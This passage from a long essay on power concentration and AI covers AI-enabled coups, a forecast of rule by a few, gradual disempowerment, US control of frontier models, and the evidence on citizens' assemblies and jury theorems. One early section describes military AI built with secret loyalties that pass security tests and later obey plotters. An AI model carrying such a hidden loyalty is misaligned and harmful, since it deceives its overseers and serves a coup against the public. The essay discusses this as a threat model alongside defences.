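Keeping several companies may not keep power divided either. According to Cotra, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all been within a few months of one another in capabilities. But if AI takes over AI research and speeds up progress tenfold, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed. To limit such a lead, Forethought suggests that governments could make the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. The leader would stay ahead, but its rivals wouldn't fall so far behind that they were helpless.

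### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry tried to seize power in Moscow. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin and thousands of supporters had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Such refusals do not always work. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government jailed him and sent other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

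Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could make such refusals irrelevant, even in established democracies. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Plotters have always had to recruit people and trust them to keep the secret, but a plotter with enough military robots would need hardly anyone.

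The leaders of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into military robots, so that the robots passed every security test but later obeyed those leaders instead of the government. Having independent experts check the robots would make this harder to hide, unless the experts all relied on the same inadequate test.

A few officials could keep the best system to themselves. They could use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers, gaining power until they could stage a coup.

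Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible if only one existed. Another safeguard would be to train military AI to refuse illegal orders. Such an AI might refuse more reliably than a soldier who is afraid of prison, but whoever controlled its training could remove the safeguard.

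In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that dictators will find it easy to automate their subordinates. Gunitsky explains that a general who can win wars can also lead a coup, so dictators have usually preferred loyal but mediocre people and governed badly as a result. AI seems to offer them both loyalty and competence. It could also watch the remaining officials without relying on informants, who have interests of their own.

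China has tried this with a system called Zero Trust, which compared government databases to find corrupt officials. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system had caught more than 8,000 of them, but some local governments had switched it off. A dictator who wants to automate the state would at first need help from the officials who stand to lose their jobs or their bribes.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) also argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. One likely weakness is that frightened people hide their opinions, which leaves little honest data for a system to learn from. These doubts are reasonable about today's AI but less reassuring about a superintelligence, both because it might learn what people think from their behaviour and because a coup needs to succeed only once.

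### A 23% chance of rule by a few

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published by Forethought in November 2026, a writer using the name nonplus estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

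The estimate is lower if those assumptions might not hold. For example, if superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment then has a 70% chance of being solved, the chance of reaching rule by a few in this way is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.23, or about 13%.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest sources of risk is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Its ruler already faces few limits at home, so a large enough lead over other countries might be enough. The other is the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. The company could supply systems to replace reluctant officials, and the politician could provide legal authority and keep regulators away.

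Routes in which a company's leader takes control add up to only about 8%. A company would have to get past its own government, and nonplus points out that the government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The police can arrest executives, and soldiers can occupy a data centre. But Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend on AI for its defence. If the government needed to stop the company that supplied that AI, its advantage could disappear, and 8% might be too low.

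All these numbers rest on judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model that uses more detailed gut estimates as inputs. Splitting a guess into parts can expose a careless assumption, but it can also multiply small errors. For example, if a takeover needs four steps and each has a 60% chance of success, the takeover has a 13% chance of succeeding. At 50% a step the chance is 6%, and at 70% it is 24%. There is no data on past AI takeovers to show which figure is closest.

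Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government is much lower, but it covers a narrower outcome, since 25 rulers might treat people kindly rather than impose totalitarianism. A decisive lead in AI also deserves more weight in an estimate that assumes superintelligence than Caplan gave it.

The two largest routes have opposite implications for a single Western project. Merging the companies might help the democracies stay ahead of an autocracy, but it would put the most powerful AI within reach of one elected leader. People will see the merger as protection if they mainly fear Beijing, or as a step toward a coup if they mainly fear a future American president. The rough estimate of 23% can't settle that disagreement, but it suggests that safeguards against company bosses alone would miss most of the danger.

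### Losing control without a ruler

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing power or any AI rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies have served people's interests largely because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to care what people wanted.

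The change could happen through ordinary business decisions. One company replaces its staff with AI and cuts its prices, so its competitors have to do the same or lose their customers. As their profits grow, the companies spend some of the money persuading politicians and the public to allow more AI. The government starts to get most of its revenue from taxes on those profits, so it depends less on its citizens. Citizens might still vote, but they could no longer threaten to strike, and the government would need few of them as soldiers or clerks.

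Premodern rulers who depended on ordinary people's taxes and labour had a better record, which supports part of this argument. Norway, however, was a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and remained one after the oil made it rich. Strong institutions can evidently survive a government's new wealth, but Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes.

Elections might continue even if a small group took control. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups, described such a future in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, candidates win by offering voters material benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Gradual disempowerment can happen without these oligarchs, since every executive and official could regret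 the result and still be unable to stop it alone.

Dividing AI among more companies would not prevent this and might speed it up, because competition forces each company to replace its workers. A central authority could order companies to keep people in important jobs. But its leaders would also need people less than before, so they might have little reason to give the order.

AI could also give ordinary people more power. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise. That would make elections work better. It would help most while voters can still remove a government, and it would help only if they have access to AI that the government does not control.

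### Power to stop without power to build

Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests, among other options, keeping several companies but requiring them to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable system. This would separate the power to stop training from the power to start it, which is the safer division when a mistake could be irreversible. The central body would have no superintelligence of its own, so it would be less tempting to seize. It could still do harm by approving only the companies that supported the president.

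Alternatively, a central project could do only the initial training and the safety tests, then give private companies models almost as good as its best. Those companies would adapt the models and sell access to them. People would have better AI than under a closed monopoly, but they would depend on the project to keep sharing its models.

Several countries could also run one project together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours this and includes a draft treaty. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, is a partial precedent. Its members voted roughly in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with about 61%. A similar share of the votes in an AI project could attract American support, but it would also let the United States outvote all the other members combined. Requiring a larger majority for dangerous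 decisions would let the other members block them together.

### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

The American government can now keep a new model off the market. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump issued in June 2026, calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly excludes a licensing requirement, but in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

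By mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Congress can still change the law, and companies can sue. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that Supreme Court rulings leave the government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download. But a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may hesitate to sue.

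The company and the officials who have access can also keep using a model while its release is delayed. A short delay for safety tests is sensible, but a long one would give a few people exclusive use of the best AI, which is one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe.

The government has been less willing to let outsiders inspect the companies. On 29 September, the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Much of the oversight therefore depends on who controls those boards.

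Two groups share control of Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, describes the structure set out in the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. A trust whose members may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own carries 50.1% of the vote, leaving ordinary shareholders with almost no control.

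The trust is the main check inside the company, because a board that the founders did not choose can dismiss the chief executive. The founders also lose their majority vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. But under the trust's original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The public does not elect the trustees or the founders.

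A board may also be unable to use its powers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees could force the board to reverse its decision because the company could not work without them. If AI did most of the research, a future board or chief executive could let employees who objected leave.

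No international body has comparable power over AI. On 23 November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to take no more than a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can't order any government to take part, so his call leaves every national check in place and the United States and China free to keep racing while they negotiate. Effective oversight would probably require both countries to let foreign inspectors examine their most advanced systems, as the American plan of 1946 would have required Stalin to admit inspectors to his atomic programme.

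## Do inclusive bodies judge better, and what happened when they were tried?

Few people outside a handful of companies and governments have any say over advanced AI. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to have a say over it, and over every other danger that could kill people on a huge scale. This would reduce the risk only if citizens judge at least as well as the people who decide now and those in power act on the citizens' judgement.

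### When a majority beats its members

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical argument that groups can judge better than individuals. Suppose three jurors must choose between two answers, and each independently picks the right one 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 jurors, the majority is right 98% of the time.

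The result reverses if each juror is right only 40% of the time. A majority of three jurors is then right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%, so a single juror would be the better judge. Voters may do worse than a coin toss on a danger nobody has seen before, especially if everyday experience suggests the wrong answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists voters' independence among the premises of Condorcet's result, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call that premise "notoriously violated". They proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. For example, suppose the evidence points to the right answer in 80% of cases, and each voter reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time. One voter is right 62% of the time, a majority of three 67%, and a majority of 101 almost 80%. A million more voters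 would not help, because the evidence misleads most voters in the other 20% of cases.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, also argue that independence and competence are in tension. People who study the same good textbook know more, but they share its mistakes. An assembly whose members listen to the same experts for months has the same problem.

### Can varied problem-solvers beat the ablest?

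Condorcet's voters only choose between two answers. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studied how groups search for an answer. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem-solver was a simple computer program with three jump lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved whenever a jump led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. In a group, the next program took over where the last one got stuck.

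Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible programs by how well they did alone, then compared the best ten with ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the random groups averaged 94.5 and the groups of the best programs averaged 92.6. The best programs tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

They also proved a theorem, which assumes that:

- no problem-solver ever makes a solution worse;
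- none can always find the best solution alone;
- for every solution except the best, somebody can improve it;
- one problem-solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the best performers from a much bigger pool.

Landemore, whose definition of democracy Cremer and Kemp use, bases much of her case for democracy on this result. She argues that nobody can know in advance which problems a country will face, so nobody can know which experts it will need. Including everyone brings in as many ways of thinking as possible. Where a whole country can't deliberate together, she would choose representatives by lot instead of electing them.

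The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have equal value, because a group may then switch back and forth between them without improving. To show why the corrected version is trivial, she imagined choosing from six problem-solvers by rolling a die. A group chosen by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six. If the best 50 are instead selected from 10,000 rolls, they will almost certainly all be copies of the best problem-solver. The theorem assumes that all six together always succeed, that the best one sometimes fails, and that copies add nothing. The first group therefore wins only because it has all six problem-solvers and the second in effect has one.

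Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, made a similar criticism of Landemore, who had written that a random group of people who think differently can beat "a bunch of Einsteins". The theorem assumes that a bunch of Einsteins is no better than one Einstein. Its assumptions also imply that groups always end in unanimous agreement, which no parliament does. Romaniega changed some of the assumptions and proved that ability beats diversity. He meant this to show how much the result depends on the assumptions, not as a discovery about society.

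Landemore's defenders can still rely on the computer experiment, which does not need large numbers of clones. Thompson thought the random groups won because they were random, not because they were diverse. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than a typical random group. But Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) found in *Diversity and Democracy* that the most diverse groups did best under the original settings.

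The disagreement probably comes from how they measured diversity. Hong and Page's score compares programs position by position, so a program with the jumps 1, 2, 3 counts as completely different from one with 3, 1, 2. In Thompson's version, ten programs could get the highest diversity score while using only 10 of the 20 possible jumps. Holman and colleagues instead built groups that repeated as few jumps as possible, which is closer to what Landemore means by different ways of thinking.

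But Holman and colleagues also found that "ability" in the experiment was mostly luck. A program's score on one half of the circle explained only about 1% of the differences in scores on the other half. In one typical run by Hong and Page, the best program averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing the best gained little.

When Holman and colleagues made neighbouring points more alike, so that skill carried over from one part of the problem to another, groups of the best performers usually won. These groups did better still if they included one or two random members. But random groups won more often when all members proposed a move at once and the group took the best one.

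Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found that nearly half of the random groups had all 12 jumps between them, so those groups could try every jump. They think diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, also warn against reading the results too broadly.

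In research on other tasks, according to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity has mattered more than ability when groups estimate a quantity, while ability has mattered more for hard technical and mathematical problems. As a rough rule, then, a government that wants to know whether a reactor design is safe should mostly ask engineers, plus a few people from other fields. It has more reason to ask widely about a danger that no one understands yet.

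The way a group works may matter as much as who belongs to it. In experiments that Yang and Sandberg review, a single factor explained 43% of the differences in small teams' performance across tasks such as brainstorming, negotiation and mathematics. Teams did better when members noticed one another's reactions and spoke for roughly equal amounts of time, and these habits mattered more than the members' IQs. A poorly chaired citizens' assembly could easily lose the benefit of its varied membership.

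### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that political power should depend partly on knowledge, an arrangement called epistocracy. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study the issues. Their mistakes don't cancel out, because well-informed people tend to favour different policies from uninformed people of the same sex, race and income. Brennan thinks citizens can object to a government that ignorant voters have chosen, just as a defendant could fairly object to a verdict if the jurors ignored the evidence and convicted on a whim.

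He suggests several remedies, including extra votes for people who pass a test and a council of knowledgeable citizens who could veto laws but not make them. Such a council could block an irreversible project, but if it could also veto safety rules, it could do as much harm as anyone else who blocks them.

He also considers a proposal by the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, in which a lottery would choose a small number of citizens, who would have to study the issues before they could vote. This is close to Landemore's assembly, so the two sides disagree less about whether ordinary people can judge well than about whether they will do the work without being made to.

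Whoever writes the test could use it to keep power. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Even a test written in good faith would probably exclude poor people at a higher rate, and they are often the most exposed to disasters. Brennan's answer is to let everyone vote and take a quiz, then estimate statistically how the same population would have voted if it had been well informed. This would exclude no one, but it would give the statisticians a lot of power.

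Knowledge also doesn't give rulers a reason to act. In Sen's account of famine, the main problem was often that rulers could stay in power while other people starved. An epistocracy might fully understand a danger and still not protect the people who had failed its voting test.

### Who saw AI progress coming?

Recent forecasts of AI progress help test Brennan's view because they concern a technical danger and researchers can now check them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

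In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

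This partly supports Brennan, because people who knew more about AI made better forecasts, and general forecasting skill did not make up for a lack of technical knowledge. Yang and Sandberg had good reason to praise forecasting tournaments, which have beaten individual experts on many short-term questions, but progress in AI was evidently hard to forecast this way.

The result gives less support to leaving AI to the companies that build it. Company leaders had the best information, but they also had products to sell and money to raise. If progress had stalled, the same optimism would have made their forecasts the least accurate. Todd scored only one period, when progress was unusually fast, so we can't tell how much of the leaders' success came from knowledge and how much from always expecting rapid progress.

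Nearly everyone else underestimated AI progress too, which weakens the argument from Condorcet's theorem that larger groups judge better. Adding more superforecasters to the panel would have made its estimate more precise, but still too low. An assembly on AI that met in early 2025 and relied on typical expert opinion would have planned for slower progress than occurred.

Still, predicting what AI will be able to do is different from deciding how much risk to accept for it. Most citizens' assemblies try to leave the facts to experts and the choice to citizens.

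### Ireland

Ireland's first large experiment was the Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, which had 66 citizens chosen at random, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved this in a 2015 referendum. On the same day, 73% rejected a proposal, based on another of its recommendations, to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21.

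A Citizens' Assembly followed in 2016, with 99 members and a judge as chair. A polling company recruited the members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region. They spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all cases. In the final votes, 64% supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, a more liberal result than many politicians had expected. In 2018, two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban.

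The assembly helped politicians deal with a question they had avoided for decades. But people disagree about abortion mainly because of their values, so this success is weak evidence that assemblies get facts right.

The same assembly then spent two weekends on climate change. At least 80% of members backed each of its 13 recommendations, which included higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon and a tax on greenhouse gases from farming, Ireland's largest source of emissions. Critics of democracy, such as Heilbroner, doubted that people would accept sacrifices for later generations. These members recommended such sacrifices after hearing the evidence, but they were not running for office, and the taxes would also fall on people who had not heard it.

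The government set out a schedule of rising carbon taxes but did not tax farm emissions. A 2021 law required Ireland to cut emissions by 51% between 2018 and 2030. In 2025, the country's Environmental Protection Agency projected a cut of at most about 23%.

The Irish assemblies also show how random selection can go wrong. In early 2018, officials found that a recruiter had brought in seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of knocking on doors. They removed the seven, who had joined after the votes on abortion and climate. Even when recruiters follow the rules, selection still favours people who are willing to take part. When Britain's parliament set up a climate assembly in 2020, organisers sent letters to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. The organisers chose 110 who matched the population on age, education, concern about climate change and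 other traits, but could not match it on willingness to give up several weekends.

### France

In 2018, a rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests in France. President Emmanuel Macron responded partly by creating a 150-member Citizens' Convention for Climate. Organisers called randomly generated telephone numbers and chose people to match the population by sex, age, education, occupation and region. The members had to find fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030.

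The members met for nine months and made 149 proposals. Macron had promised that these would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. When the members reported in June 2020, he immediately rejected three, including a 4% tax on large dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. The government and parliament weakened many others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. In early 2021, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

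The convention did not propose a new carbon tax, although many economists consider it the cheapest way to cut emissions. After the yellow vest protests, leaving it out may have been good political judgement or a mistake. In either case, the organisers could have influenced the decision, because they chose most of the speakers and a team of lawyers and specialists helped turn the members' ideas into legal texts. Members could ask for other experts, but people new to a subject may not know whom to ask for.

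The German-speaking region of Belgium has a partial remedy for this kind of capture. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen the topics for its assemblies, so politicians cannot keep an awkward question off the agenda. The regional parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them.

### Two decisions about nuclear power

South Korea went further and let citizens decide in practice. Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 after promising to cancel two half-built nuclear reactors. His government paused construction, surveyed about 20,000 people chosen at random, and drew a panel of 500 from them. The 471 who finished studied the question for about a month and then met for three days. Support for completing the reactors rose from 37% in the first survey to 59.5%, mainly because undecided people made up their minds. Moon accepted the result,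 and work resumed. The process took about three months, much less than in France.

A year earlier, the result in South Australia had been very different. An official commission of inquiry found that the state could safely store other countries' nuclear waste and earn a lot of money from it. The government then asked a jury of about 350 citizens, again chosen at random. Two-thirds said the plan should not go ahead under any circumstances, partly because they did not trust the government or its economic forecasts. The government later dropped it.

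Both bodies dealt with a technical danger, and neither simply followed the leader who had convened it. It is much harder to say which of them judged correctly. Even if the Korean reactors run safely for 60 years, that would not prove the risk was worth taking. The jurors in Australia may have been too suspicious, or they may have noticed something that the commission's specialists were likely to miss. Researchers would need to compare many similar decisions by citizens and experts to tell which group better judges the risk of rare disasters.

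### Assemblies for the world and for AI

In June 2015, about 10,000 people in 76 countries spent a day discussing climate policy in an exercise called World Wide Views. Local organisers chose participants to reflect each country's population. Most participants wanted a long-term goal of zero emissions, and about two-thirds wanted it to be legally binding on every country. The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted that December, includes a goal of balancing emissions and removals after 2050. But countries set their own targets, and the agreement doesn't oblige them to meet these. Diplomats had been discussing the long-term goal for years, so it is doubtful that the participants influenced it.

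The Global Assembly of 2021 was smaller and more intensive. Organisers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local groups found volunteers near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and views on climate change. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters. In their declaration, they asked governments to share the burden of cutting emissions fairly and to make severe damage to nature a crime. Members presented it at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had promised to act on it, and the conference did not adopt it.

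Assemblies on AI have had even less power. In November 2023, while governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety, a People's Panel of 11 randomly selected people attended public events around the summit. They called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens for three weekends in early 2024 to advise on the European Union's approach to AI, but negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI law in December 2023, so the panel came too late to shape it.

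In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model to follow the most popular ones. It later added one principle from this exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model, Claude. The public influenced a product, but the company decided which question to ask and which answers to use.

An assembly on dangerous technology would also have to keep secrets. Members could not judge a new method of making pathogens without learning something about it, and a secret is more likely to leak from 100 people than from five. American grand juries suggest that this problem is manageable. In federal cases, 16 to 23 citizens hear evidence in secret and can refuse to charge a suspect.

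US grand juries rarely refuse to bring charges. In 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries declined to bring charges in 11. This is partly because prosecutors usually drop weak cases before that stage. But prosecutors also choose nearly all the evidence, and jurors can't discuss it with outsiders who might notice what is missing. A secret assembly on AI or biological weapons would depend on its organisers for evidence in the same way, unless it also heard from independent experts with access to the same secrets.

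### Who speaks for people not yet born?

A lottery can't select people who haven't been born, so a few countries have created offices to represent future generations. Israel's parliament set one up in 2001. Its commissioner could ask for time to study a bill, which gave him influence because a delay could be enough to stop it. Members of parliament complained about interference and cost, and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006.

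In 2008, Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations, who could investigate complaints and take part in court cases. A new law that took effect in 2012 reduced the ombudsman to a deputy in a larger office, with fewer independent powers.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations, and bodies that don't follow them must publish their reasons. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, though cost was also a major reason. The Welsh office has lasted longer than the Israeli one, perhaps because it threatens politicians less.

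A group can also represent future people without a separate office, by having one of its members speak for them. In a 2017 experiment in Japan, Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues asked groups of three to divide money in a way that affected later groups. Only 28% of groups chose the option that left later groups as well off, compared with 60% when one member had to speak for those later groups. An assembly could easily copy this, but the stakes in the experiment were small, and a member speaking for people in 2150 would still have to guess what they will want.

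Kemp would go well beyond advisory bodies. After publishing *Goliath's Curse*, he called for citizens' assemblies and juries to run much of government, and for a cap on personal wealth of about $10 million. He also wants juries to oversee large companies. He argues that if a jury had supervised the oil companies when their scientists first warned about global warming, it would never have let the companies bury the findings.

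Kemp is probably right about the jurors' reaction. It would be harder to make sure they saw the findings. A company that hides research from the public could also hide it from a jury, unless the jury could demand documents and protect employees who came forward. A wealth cap would make it harder for rich people to buy influence or fund dangerous projects alone, but it would do nothing about state weapons programmes. Governments would also have to stop the rich from moving their money abroad, which would require a good deal of the authority he distrusts.

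### Which remedy for which failure?

Assemblies address only some of the ways in which concentrated authority can go wrong. Other failures need different remedies.

| Failure | Remedy that fits it best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders accept risks that fall on others | A citizens' assembly decides which risks are acceptable | The government may ignore it |
| Advisers share a blind spot | Experts from several fields, with some outsiders | Shared evidence may mislead them all |
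| Subordinates hide bad news | Protected whistle-blowers, a free press and outside inspectors | Someone still has to act on the warning |
| One person can start something irreversible | A second approval from someone the first cannot dismiss | It may block a necessary act |
| Emergency powers outlast the emergency | Expiry dates and votes that need growing majorities | A minority may end them too soon |
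| Leaders neglect the distant future | An independent office that can delay decisions | Politicians can abolish it |

An assembly could set rules for emergencies in advance, while its members have time to hear evidence and change their minds. It could decide, for example, when a government may impose a lockdown or who must agree to a nuclear first strike. It is poor at discovering hidden dangers, because it usually meets after somebody has identified the problem, and it is too slow to command an emergency response.

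The main limit on every advisory body is that the government can choose which recommendations to follow, as the French and Irish governments did. One solution is to send the proposals directly to voters. British Columbia did this in 2005 after an assembly of 160 randomly chosen citizens recommended a new voting system. Nearly 58% of voters supported the change, but it failed because the government required 60%. Voters may also know much less about a proposal than the assembly did.

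Giving an assembly the final say would solve that problem, but voters can't remove members whose term has already ended. A narrower power would be safer, such as the right to delay an irreversible project for a year while independent experts check it. That would protect people against a reckless project in their own country, but not against one in a country whose government had refused to give its citizens the same right.
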